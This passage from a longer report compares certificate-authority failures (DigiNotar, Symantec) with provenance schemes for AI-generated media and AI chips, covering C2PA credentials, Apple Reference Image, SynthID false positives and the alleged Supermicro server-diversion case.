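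DigiNotar had passed its audits before the intrusion. De Bruijn (2008), an auditor at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, reported on the company under WebTrust, an audit scheme for certificate authorities, with the usual caution that "errors or fraud may occur and not be detected". After a further audit, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system met European standards for issuing certificates. That certificate was valid for three years from 1 November 2010, and the intruder got in less than eight months after that date.

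*Evaluatie PKI* (IJzinga and Vlug, 2012), a review that two Dutch ministries commissioned, explains how a company with poor security could hold such a certificate. The auditors assessed whether its procedures met the standard but checked only a sample of its computer systems. Their reports were confidential and recorded only shortcomings, so later readers could not tell whether the auditors had judged the weak security measures adequate or had not examined them. Until 2011, the responsible regulator assigned 0.3 of a full-time post to the whole scheme and relied on the auditors' statements.

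The review found that DigiNotar had not told its auditor or the government agency that ran the state's certificate scheme about the break-in, although its contracts required it to report such incidents. IJzinga and Vlug could not establish why. DigiNotar did not inform the browser makers either. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) lists this failure among the reasons Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, permanently removed the company from its list of trusted authorities. Some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own website for browser add-ons.

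Removing DigiNotar from the list was not quite enough, because other authorities could have signed certificates for DigiNotar itself, and browsers could then still have accepted it. A second update therefore made Firefox explicitly reject DigiNotar's certificates, according to a security advisory (Mozilla, 2011). Other browser makers also withdrew their trust, and a Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

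### What the named issuer can say

Zamora's certificates were forgeries because Safran had not issued them. The false Google certificate was a genuine DigiNotar certificate, in that DigiNotar's real key had signed it, but its contents were untrue. If Safran had digitally signed its certificates, any buyer who checked would have detected Zamora's forgeries, and the same is true of Crowley's invoices and their supposed issuers. Checking the signature could not expose the false Google certificate, because its valid signature made it believable.

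An issuer can also sign a false statement without any break-in. In January 2001 VeriSign, a large American certificate authority, issued two software-signing certificates to someone who falsely claimed to work for Microsoft. VeriSign later discovered its mistake and revoked them. Microsoft warned the public in March and had to release a Windows update, because its software could not automatically detect that VeriSign had revoked the certificates.

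The two kinds of fraud also differ in what a buyer learns by asking the issuer.

| Case | Who made the certificate | What was false | What the named issuer could tell a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOG Technics | Zamora | That Safran had issued it | "We did not issue this" |
| VeriSign, 2001 | VeriSign, which had believed a false applicant | That the holder worked for Microsoft | "It is ours", until VeriSign found its mistake |
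| DigiNotar, 2011 | An intruder using DigiNotar's systems | That the holder was Google | "Good", although DigiNotar had no record of it |

When a browser met a certificate, it could check with the issuer's server whether the certificate was still good. Prins explains that DigiNotar's server, following the technical standard of the time, returned "good" for any serial number the company had not revoked, including numbers that appeared nowhere in its records. A clear search by the Art Loss Register has a similar limitation. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed its server to reject every certificate that was not on a list of known ones.

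Nobody could tell from DigiNotar's own records how many false certificates existed, either. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the company generally kept its system logs on the same servers that the intruder had controlled, and that somebody had tampered with the logs. A suspicious entry was therefore some evidence of misuse, but the lack of one didn't show that no misuse had occurred. The Tate was in much the same position after Drewe planted false records in its archive.

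### Symantec and the public logs

The most important test of Certificate Transparency, Google's system of public logs, involved Symantec, an American security company. Symantec had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010 and also owned several other brands, including Thawte. By Google's count, it had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates as of early 2015.

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Chrome's policy already called for authorities to log certificates of that class, so the certificate appeared in public logs, and Google announced the discovery on 18 September. Symantec said that its staff had created the certificate during internal testing, that it was valid for one day, and that it had never left the company's control. Symantec dismissed the employees involved.

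Symantec's first review found 23 test certificates that should not have existed. Google's engineers found more in a few minutes by searching the logs. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 web addresses, and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016.

In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more improper certificates in the logs. Some had been issued in July 2016 for example.com, an address reserved for documentation. Symantec identified 127 improper certificates and traced them to a Korean partner company that processed applications for it. In March Google's engineers wrote that the problem extended to at least 30,000 certificates issued over several years. Symantec had let at least four outside companies cause certificates to be issued, and Google concluded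 that it had not supervised them properly.

Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading, and said the 127 certificates had harmed no one. The companies disagreed partly because Symantec counted certificates it knew were wrong, while Google counted certificates whose checks it could no longer rely on. The logs could not settle the disagreement because they show the name on a certificate, but not whether anyone checked that the applicant was entitled to that name.

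The cases differ greatly in how long the false certificates went unnoticed:

| Case | First false certificate | When somebody noticed | Delay | Public log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOG Technics | January 2019 | June 2023 | About four and a half years | No |
| DigiNotar, inside the company | 10 July 2011 | 19 July 2011 | 9 days | No |
| DigiNotar, in public | 10 July 2011 | 28 August 2011 | 49 days | No |
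| Symantec's google.com certificate | 14 September 2015 | By 18 September 2015 | At most 4 days | Yes |
| Symantec's example.com certificates | July 2016 | January 2017 | About six months | Yes |

These cases are too few, and the frauds too different, to give a typical delay. The two Symantec rows show that a log speeds up discovery only if somebody is monitoring it for the right name. Google monitors the logs for its own addresses, whereas nobody had much reason to watch for example.com.

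The two DigiNotar rows suggest that a log's main benefit may be disclosure. DigiNotar discovered its problem in only nine days but then did not disclose it for nearly six weeks, during which the interception in Iran took place. Symantec could not have kept the certificate secret in 2015, because Google could see it in a log without Symantec's cooperation.

### Who the issuers are in AI schemes

AI attestation schemes also depend on issuers, although few of them are called certificate authorities. For models signed through Sigstore, the issuer is a login provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. For remote attestation, it is the chipmaker. For photographs, it is often the company that installs a signing key in each camera, and a published trust list determines whose certificates are accepted by programs that read content credentials.

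Each of these issuers can fail in the three ways that web authorities did. It could issue a certificate to the wrong applicant, an intruder could gain the use of its key, or its staff and partners could ignore the rules. In all three cases, a user would still see a valid signature.

The schemes differ in whether anyone else could notice:

| Issuer | What it vouches for | Outsiders who could notice a false certificate |
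|---|---|---|
| Login provider | The signer controlled this account | The account's owner, by watching Sigstore's public log |
| Camera or phone maker | The key belongs to one of its devices | Hardly anyone |
| Chipmaker | The report came from one of its chips | Hardly anyone, unless the buyers of its chips keep records too |

Like Google in 2015, a model developer knows what it has signed, so it could recognise a false certificate issued in its name. A false certificate for a camera would not name any outsider, and no one outside the maker has a list of the cameras that should exist. The maker would have to find the problem itself, as DigiNotar did, and then choose to tell people.

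A public log of device certificates would help less than the public logs of web certificates do, because outsiders could not tell which entries were extra. It would still prevent the maker from later denying that an entry existed, and it would give investigators a complete list of certificates, which Fox-IT did not have at DigiNotar.

Asking the issuer is still worthwhile. TAP's question to Safran, the manufacturer, worked because Safran had its own employment records and no interest in defending the certificate. A buyer of AI chips could ask the maker whether it had sold a chip with a given serial number. This would expose a forger who had only imitated the maker's papers, but not one who could use the maker's key and records.

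### Issuers too large to remove

In September 2011, during a discussion of DigiNotar on a public mailing list, the computer scientist Peter Gutmann wrote, "Imagine if this happened with a larger CA like Verisign." He meant that browsers could reject a false certificate they did not know about only by rejecting its issuer. Abalea (2011), in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, replied that the main reason for removing DigiNotar was its failure to behave as a trusted party should, not the unknown certificates.

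Both Abalea and Gutmann had a point. Comodo, a larger authority, suffered a similar attack in March 2011, possibly by the same intruder. It revoked nine false certificates, promptly told the browser makers, and stayed on their lists. Comodo's openness could support Abalea's view. The case could also support Gutmann's, because Comodo knew which certificates were false, so browsers could block those nine and leave the others alone. Comodo's size may have helped too, and we can't tell from this case which explanation is right.

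Even DigiNotar proved hard to remove in the Netherlands. IJzinga and Vlug report that lawyers used its certificates to communicate with the courts, and that the port of Rotterdam needed them to clear goods through customs. Government bodies also used them to exchange data with the tax authority. The agency in charge of the state's certificate scheme planned to disconnect DigiNotar, but held off when it understood what else would stop working. The government arranged for Microsoft to release its update later in the Netherlands than elsewhere. The justice inspectorate, Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, wrote that the affair occupied the national crisis organisation for two weeks.

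Mozilla had also made an exception at first. It explained, in a statement quoted on the software site Launchpad, that the Dutch government believed the certificates DigiNotar issued under the state scheme were unaffected and had asked Mozilla to keep accepting them. The government withdrew the request after auditing the company. Fox-IT had concluded that it could not rule out false certificates under the state scheme either. After the bankruptcy, DigiNotar kept operating on a small scale under the ministry's direction because an important tax process still depended on it.

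Six years after Gutmann's remark, browser makers had to decide what to do about Symantec's certificate business, which had once been VeriSign's. Under Chrome's final plan, published in September 2017, the browser would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 starting in April 2018, and all remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems starting in October 2018. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in the combined company. DigiCert then issued replacement certificates from its own systems.

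Mozilla planned to complete its own removal in October 2018 but postponed it because more than 1% of the million most popular websites were still using the old certificates. It went ahead in December. About a year and a half passed between Google's first proposal and the end of trust in Chrome, compared with days for DigiNotar. During that year and a half, users continued to rely on an issuer that the browser makers had already judged unreliable.

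Symantec had been required to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. Outsiders could inspect those certificates, so Chrome could wait until last to reject them. Nobody had a reliable list of the certificates DigiNotar had issued, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues noted that a false certificate might be indistinguishable from a real one. Browser makers therefore had to reject everything from DigiNotar. A complete public record makes it possible to withdraw trust partially or gradually, which matters most for an issuer with many honest customers.

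Removing a failed authority would be harder in some respects under AI schemes. The owner of a website can replace a certificate in an afternoon, often without charge. The owner of a chip or camera whose key was installed at the factory may have to replace the device, and a photographer cannot retake last year's pictures with a new key. Checkers could keep accepting signatures made before the failure if they had reliable evidence of when each was made. Sigstore's log provides such evidence for models, so a developer whose login provider failed would mainly need to sign future releases under another identity and tell users to expect the change.

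A chipmaker would also be harder to replace than a certificate authority. Symantec's customers could move to any of dozens of other authorities, and DigiCert took over its whole certificate business. Only a few companies design the chips used to train the largest AI models. A government that stopped accepting reports from the leading chipmaker would lose track of most of the chips it wanted to monitor. It would probably keep accepting the reports and also ask for evidence that does not depend on the maker's key, such as inspections or sales records.

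An issuer that is hard to replace has less to fear from admitting a mistake, but also less to fear from hiding it. DigiNotar's collapse may have taught other small issuers to keep quiet, although it collapsed partly because it had kept quiet itself. Browser makers now rely on routine disclosure of smaller failings. *PKIoverheid*, a page on Mozilla's public problem tracker, Bugzilla, lists the corrective steps that followed a 2025 audit of KPN, a Dutch telecoms company that issues certificates under the government scheme that once included DigiNotar. Each step has a deadline and a status, and two of the four were marked "Won't do".

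## Content credentials for photographs and AI-generated media

Content credentials apply the web's system of certificate authorities to photographs, video and sound. A camera, phone or editing program signs a record of how it made a file, and a viewer's software checks the signature against a list of approved authorities. The rules come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Google. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded with others in 2019, promotes the format and publishes free software for it.

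Much of the trouble with revocation arises because photographs may need to be verified long after they are taken. A web certificate has to work only while somebody is visiting the site, but a photograph may become evidence in a trial ten years later, when the camera's certificate has long expired.

### How a photograph gets its credentials

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, reached version 2.3 in December 2025. Under it, a camera that supports the format does the following when someone takes a picture:

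1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions, such as details of the camera and a small preview image.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds that as well. C2PA calls this hash a hard binding.
3. It lists all the assertions in one document, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key.
5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the JPEG file.

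"Content credential" is the everyday name for a manifest. The manifest is stored inside the file it describes, so the camera leaves the manifest's bytes out of the hash.

The signer makes some of the assertions itself and collects others, such as a caption that the photographer typed. The signature protects the caption from later changes but doesn't make it true. Under C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications should not provide judgments about whether provenance data is good or bad, only about whether it belongs to the file, is correctly formed and is free from tampering.

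Hard bindings break easily. If a website shrinks a picture, the new file doesn't match the old hash, and the manifest can also get lost. C2PA therefore allows soft bindings too, which are either fingerprints that software computes from the picture's content or invisible watermarks in the picture. Software can use either to look up a lost manifest in an online repository. A fingerprint is less exact than a hash because near-copies of a picture can share it, so somebody may still have to compare the pictures by eye.

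When an editing program changes a photograph, it adds a second manifest that refers to the first, so a picture can collect a long history as it passes through a newsroom. An editor can remove an assertion, such as a location that would endanger a source, but the new claim has to declare the removal. A viewer can check the earlier signatures and look at the preview images, but can test only the last manifest's hash against the file, because the earlier hashes belong to versions the viewer doesn't have. The viewer therefore has to trust the editing software to have verified the link between the published picture and the photographer's original, much as later buyers of a painting rely on the first auction house's checks.

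### Who may sign

The C2PA Trust List names the certificate authorities that may issue signing certificates. C2PA (2025) says it provided for the list in January 2024 but kept it internal and unofficial until recently. The Content Authenticity Initiative says an older interim list has been frozen since 1 January 2026. C2PA intends to end support for certificates under the interim list eventually, without forcing companies to move early.

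The official list is now part of a conformance programme, in which C2PA evaluates products and allows only approved ones to receive certificates from the listed authorities. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, reports that applicants in the first phase simply declare that they meet the requirements, because audits would have been complicated and C2PA wanted to start quickly. DigiNotar failed despite passing outside audits, and a company's own declaration deserves less weight than an audit, so approval may mean less than it seems to.

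The programme began with two assurance levels, which rate how well a product protects its signing process. An authority writes the level into each certificate, so checking software can read it. The level describes the product's design. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* states that a particular device may receive a certificate at a lower level than its model could reach. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

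Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe what Google did to get there. Before Google's certificate authority issues a certificate, the phone sends it a signed hardware report, which is a form of remote attestation. The authority uses the report to confirm four things:

- The phone is genuine and started up with an approved version of Android.
- Its security updates are recent enough.
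- The request came from the real camera app.
- The phone generated the private key inside a hardened security chip.

Lynch and Hanna, who work at Google, acknowledge that all of this depends on the app and the operating system being sound and up to date. Google designs the Pixel and its main chip, writes the camera app and runs the authority that certifies them. No outsider helps decide whether a particular phone deserves its certificate.

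### What a viewer sees, and what a missing record means

In September 2026 Google Messages, a texting app, began showing content credentials on Android phones. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, explains that users can view them by pressing and holding a picture, tapping "Info" and looking for "How this was made". The entry gives the file's origin and editing history, including any use of AI tools. The app does not indicate whether a picture is real, and it shows no history for files without credentials.

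Most pictures have no credentials. Older cameras don't produce them, and C2PA made the system voluntary and encourages software makers to let photographers leave information out. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of anything, though it would be stronger evidence if most cameras signed their pictures.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 news pictures are fake and that none of the fakes carries a credential. If 10% of the 900 genuine pictures have credentials, 910 pictures have none, and 11% of those are fake, barely more than the 10% among all the pictures. If half of the genuine pictures have credentials, 18% of the pictures without them are fake. If 90% have them, 190 pictures are left without, and 53% of those are fake. An editor could then reasonably treat a missing credential as a warning, but 90 genuine pictures would also come under suspicion, perhaps because they were taken with old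 cameras that don't add credentials.

Lynch and Hanna cite research showing a problem with labelling only AI-generated pictures, which is that people who see labels on some of them wrongly assume that unlabelled pictures are not AI-generated. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. For that reason, the Pixel camera attaches credentials to every JPEG photograph it takes, with or without AI. Google wants people to sort media by whether it comes with proof of how it was made. This is a sounder division than "AI" and "not AI", but nearly every picture taken so far lacks such proof.

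### Marks that the law requires

Most lawmakers have chosen to require labels on AI output. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both a visible label and a record in the file's metadata. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Act's 2024 text set this requirement to start in August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market more time.

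California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in the pictures, video and sound their systems make, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting those marks. Legislators amended the act in 2025 to start in August 2026 and to cover platforms and cameras. From 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data they find in a file and may not knowingly strip it out. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users include a hidden provenance mark in what they capture.

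None of these laws requires C2PA's format by name, although content credentials are an obvious way to comply. The laws bind companies, but a forger can run a freely available model at home and add no mark. California's rule for cameras may help more in the long run, because people who take real photographs have a reason to keep the proof.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs with content credentials. Within eight days, the photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera would sign a picture containing material it had not verified. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that he first obtained a valid signature on a picture from a camera without a certificate. In the following weeks he obtained one on an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

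Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. It then told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. The credentials on their pictures, Nikon wrote, "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". It also switched off its own online checking for all Nikon cameras, not just the Z6 III, according to heise's *Photo news*.

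These steps left two gaps. The suspension stopped new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Other companies' checking sites also still accepted the false pictures. C2PA's software toolkit could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but the available checking tools did not do this by default. When Horshack forced a tool to check, it correctly rejected his pictures. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2001, when Windows could not automatically detect that VeriSign had revoked two certificates.

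Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. heise was harsher, arguing that if the first link in the chain is weak, the strength of the rest doesn't matter. It suggested that camera makers test each other's firmware before release, even if that delayed new products. It also judged that the damage was probably minor, because few people used credentials yet. No one is known to have used a false Z6 III picture to deceive anybody, and the outsider who found the flaw published it.

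Because of the flaw, nobody could tell genuine signatures from false ones by checking them, so everyone who had signed genuine pictures with the new firmware lost their proof of authenticity.

### Revoked certificates and old photographs

C2PA uses time-stamping authorities so that a photograph's credentials can still be verified after the signing certificate expires. The Content Authenticity Initiative compares such an authority to a notary. The signing software sends the authority a hash of the data, and the authority returns a signed statement of the time. A checker can use this statement to confirm that the camera signed the picture while its certificate was still valid. Time-stamping authorities are also trust anchors, and C2PA keeps a separate trust list for them.

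According to C2PA's security guidance, a manifest can pass a check indefinitely, even after its certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. Software can record the certificate's revocation status when it signs a picture, so a viewer's software does not have to check online years later. C2PA also allows an issuer to revoke some of a certificate's signatures and keep others, depending on their time-stamps.

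These rules work well when a key is stolen. If a thief takes a key on 1 June, the issuer can withdraw trust from everything signed after that date, and pictures signed in May stay valid. The thief can't easily backdate a new picture, because someone other than the signer issues the time-stamp.

They suit a faulty product less well. Suppose a camera has a flaw from the day of its release, someone signs a false picture on day 5, and the maker revokes the certificate on day 16. The outcome depends on what the checking software does:

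| Rule the software follows | False picture from day 5 | Genuine picture from day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores revocation | Passes | Passes |
| Rejects signatures made after day 16 | Passes | Passes |
| Rejects signatures made since the release | Fails | Fails |

No choice of date separates the false picture from the genuine one. A stored status doesn't help either, because the certificate's status was good on day 5. Nikon had to choose the third rule, and its email to users in effect did so. For the rule to work, the issuer has to backdate the revocation to the start of the flaw, and the viewer's software has to look up revocations made after the picture. Software that relies on the stored time-stamp to avoid an online check would miss those revocations.

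### The highest assurance level, and one key per picture

In August 2026 a researcher showed an AI-generated image that passed as an unedited photograph from a phone app with C2PA's highest assurance level, level 2. An assurance level records that a design met certain requirements when C2PA assessed it. That is a reason to expect fewer failures than with an unprotected app, but the level shown in a certificate doesn't tell viewers about flaws discovered later.

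Google's privacy measures also affect how anyone could recall pictures after a flaw. If a phone signed all its photographs with one key, a stranger could use that key to link a picture someone posted anonymously to one they posted under their name. Lynch and Hanna write that the Pixel 10 therefore uses each key and certificate for only one picture, and that even Google cannot link a user's pictures to one another.

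This is good protection for a photographer in danger. But if investigators found that a phone had produced false pictures, Google would seem to have no way to identify and revoke that phone's other photographs. It could revoke the pictures one at a time as they turned up, or withdraw every certificate from some period, which would hurt honest owners as Nikon's recall did.

### Apple Reference Image

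Apple announced its own system, which signs the data in the sensor itself, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Apple (2026) objects to the C2PA approach because a camera or program attaches the record after the sensor has captured the picture. Anyone who can interfere between the sensor and the signature can change the picture first, and a viewer can't detect it. A failure at any later point in the editing chain has the same effect.

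The main steps, from Apple's description and from Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, are these:

1. Each sensor generates its own key on the production line and never releases the private half. Apple certifies the public half.
2. The photographer turns on a special mode, and the sensor restarts in a state that prevents its own software from altering the pixels.
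3. The sensor signs the raw data as soon as it captures them. The phone's security chip signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom setting.
4. The phone stores the result as a "secure digital negative".
5. If the photographer chooses to develop the negative, the phone sends it to Apple's servers. They check the signatures, confirm from a factory record that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same phone, and do the minimum processing needed to make a viewable picture.
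6. Apple signs the finished picture.

The fifth step is necessary because raw sensor data don't look like a photograph. For example, each point on a sensor usually records only one colour, and software has to fill in the others. Earlier systems signed the picture after this processing, so they had to trust the phone's software. Apple moved the processing to servers. According to Apple, an attacker can't subvert these servers by taking over a phone, and even Apple can't see the picture there.

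The photographer gets an ordinary photograph, which they can edit freely, and a Reference Image. Anything they erase from the photograph is still visible in the Reference Image. The phone deletes the negative after 30 days unless the owner saves it.

Apple uses two signed time-stamps to bound the time of capture. The phone collects a stamp from Apple at regular intervals, every 15 minutes on average, and keeps the latest. The sensor data include that stamp, so the phone must have taken the picture after Apple issued it. After the picture, the phone requests a second stamp, which sets the latest possible time. If the stamps date from 14:05 and 14:20, the phone took the picture between those times. If the phone has no signal all day, the window is much wider, but the capture time still falls within it.

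Apple presents this as an advance on systems that rely on the phone's ordinary clock and on systems that tie pictures to a device or person. Both criticisms apply to some cameras, but not to the Pixel 10. A year earlier, Lynch and Hanna had described its protected clock, which the rest of the phone's software can't set, and its use of a separate certificate for each picture. Signing in the sensor is the larger difference between the two phones.

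Apple also runs a fraud check that doesn't depend on keys. Gregory, who worked on C2PA's guidelines for preventing harm and had a briefing from Apple before the launch, reports that an AI model examines the raw data for the physical traits Apple expects from its sensors. The model gives each picture a score, rather than the pass or fail of a signature check, and keeps a running score for each sensor. If a sensor's pictures drift too far from what it should produce, Apple can revoke all of them. Apple keeps the model's workings secret so that forgers can't study them.

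Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took which picture, so it can revoke a single picture or every picture from one sensor. Outsiders can't tell which revoked pictures came from the same sensor. According to a passage quoted in Schneier's *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026), phones store the list of revoked pictures and check it locally, so Apple doesn't learn which pictures people are looking at.

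The systems differ in how narrowly the maker can recall pictures:

| System | What the viewer's software checks | Recall of one picture | Recall of everything from one device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon Z6 III, 2025 | A certificate loaded onto the camera | Only with others from the same camera | Yes |
| Pixel 10 | A new certificate for each picture | Yes | Apparently not, as Google keeps no link between the pictures |
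| Apple Reference Image | The same Apple signature on every picture | Yes | Yes, from Apple's private record |

Apple could have withdrawn the pictures from a single faulty sensor without affecting anyone else's, but a flaw in every sensor of that model would have left it with the same unpleasant choice as Nikon.

### One company, and photographs of screens

The drawback of Apple's design is that it depends entirely on Apple. Apple certifies the sensors, runs the servers, signs the pictures, keeps the revocation record and judges what looks fraudulent by a method nobody else can examine. One reader of Schneier's blog remarked that Apple now vouches for a picture where a photographer or institution used to. Another thought Apple could have done the same with C2PA's open standard. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers objected that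 the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

A third reader of the blog worried that someone could abuse revocation to discredit every picture on a journalist's phone, either by taking over the phone or merely by alleging that it was compromised. This is speculative, and Apple has an obvious interest in preventing it. But because the record of sensors is private, a photographer whose pictures Apple withdrew would find it hard to show that Apple was wrong.

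Outsiders would struggle to notice a false signature from Apple, as they would with other camera makers' certificates, and every picture Apple signs carries the same certificate. However, Apple describes its servers as auditable, which could let researchers confirm what software the servers run.

A photographer could keep the negative as a second piece of evidence, since the sensor signed it independently of Apple's servers. However, another reader quoted an Apple support page warning that an undeveloped picture may contain the phone's serial number and parts of the scene that the zoom had cropped out. Showing the negative could compromise the anonymity that the system was meant to protect.

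The other common objection is that somebody could photograph a screen. A signature on a sensor's data shows that the recorded light reached the sensor. If that light came from a monitor displaying a fake, the signature is valid and the record is accurate, but the viewer may still believe in an event that never happened. Gregory notes that makers of specialist evidence apps have long checked for photographs of screens to detect fraud, and that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether Apple's check does the same.

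heise considers the objection overrated. A stranger who publishes a picture of the American president that he took from his monitor in a small German town has little credibility, because C2PA's record can include who took a picture, where, when and with what. If a known agency photographer publishes it from outside the White House, her name is evidence too. This is a fair defence of credentials that carry such details. It works less well for Reference Image, which deliberately omits the photographer's name and doesn't depend on location. The features that protect a witness in a war zone also remove the facts that would make a photographed screen look suspicious.

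A viewer can recover some of that context by other means. The time bounds rule out pictures taken before or after an event, and other people's photographs of the same scene may match the picture or contradict it. A picture that a newspaper received directly from a correspondent it knows has a known source, whether or not the file records it.

### False alarms in Google's detector

Another approach is to examine the picture itself, as conservators tested the pigments in a suspect painting. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID into media that its AI tools make. On 7 October 2026 it opened a detector for the watermark to everyone (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). The detector's advantage over content credentials is that it still works after someone has stripped out the metadata. It can't identify AI fakes made with tools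 that don't add the watermark.

It can also wrongly identify images as AI-made or edited. Two weeks after the opening, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the tool had identified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results were wrong. Full Fact cautiously calls the images "apparently real", which is sensible because a politician may not know about every change an assistant or an app made before posting.

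Earlier problems involved Gemini, Google's chatbot, which could also check for the watermark. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked it about a picture that the White House had altered to show an arrested activist crying. Gemini first attributed the picture to Google's AI, then called it authentic, and in a third test reported that Google's AI had not made it. The White House never disputed that the picture was doctored. In July 2026, Schenk (2026) found in *Warning* that Gemini contradicted its own earlier result for the same video file and gave both false positives and false negatives in the same chat. These errors may have come from how the chatbot handled the results rather than from the watermark, but a user could not have told which.

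Even a low false-alarm rate matters when few pictures are fake. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 pictures, 20 of which contain the watermark, and the detector finds all 20. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 980, or about 20 pictures, then about half of the pictures it flags are genuine. The 2% is hypothetical, because we can't determine the true rate from five mistaken results.

A politician who disputes a result from Google's detector has to ask Google or persuade a fact-checker to investigate, whereas someone who disputes a pigment test can send a sample to another laboratory, as happened with Beltracchi's Campendonk, where a second scientist confirmed the result. A signed original from the camera would be better evidence for the politician, but an Apple camera would have produced one only if the photographer had turned on the special mode before taking the picture.

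## Records of where AI chips are and how they are used

A photograph's content credentials can be stored in its file, but an AI server is usually linked to its paperwork by a serial number on a sticker. The United States requires a licence to send its most powerful AI chips to China, so manufacturers and export officials try to track the chips after they leave the country. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men over a scheme to send servers to China while replicas with stickers stood in for the real ones.

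### The replica servers

The servers came from Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a California company that builds them around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that AI developers use to train and run models. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors name Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker they call a "fixer". They allege that the scheme worked like this:

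1. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use.
2. Supermicro delivered the servers to Company-1, often by way of its facilities in Taiwan.
3. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.
4. The group put thousands of non-working replicas in the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real servers.

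Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The group accused of the diversion filled a warehouse with replica servers for a company audit in August 2025, and reused some of them in December for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before the December inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers.

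Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, writes that the stickers came from real shipping documents. The Department of Justice's announcement does not specify whether the stickers were genuine. Their authenticity makes little difference to an inspector who compares stickers with a list of serial numbers, because a good copy matches the list too.

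Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers. The only diverted shipments they put a value on, at least $510 million, left between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion reported in headlines as the size of the scheme is what Company-1 spent on servers in 2024 and 2025.

If the allegations are right, Supermicro's sales records were accurate about which servers it had sold and who had paid for them, but wrong about who would use them. Stickers on replica servers then allegedly hid the fact that the real ones had gone. Eden, who registered himself as the painter of the Mona Lisa, had warned of a similar substitution, in which an owner sells a copy of a painting with its certificate and keeps the original.

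### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

Of the three, only Sun has pleaded guilty. On 8 October 2026 he admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). The March charges had not included obstruction. News reports of the plea list the counts but not what he told the judge, so they don't show that he confessed to every detail in the indictment. His plea also doesn't establish what anyone else knew. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun made a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027.

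Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026) gave 2 November 2026 as the start of his trial. According to Patel, the court has since moved it to March 2027, because Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Chang has not appeared in court.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which describes itself as a victim (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*). In 2024 one of its directors reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around the rules. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that the smuggling scheme began around October 2023, before that review.

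The Department of Justice credits the FBI and the Commerce Department with identifying the scheme, but does not explain in its announcement what first made them suspicious. The evidence it describes, the camera footage and the messages the group exchanged on encrypted apps, did not come from the records that were supposed to show where the servers were.

### Purchase and customer records

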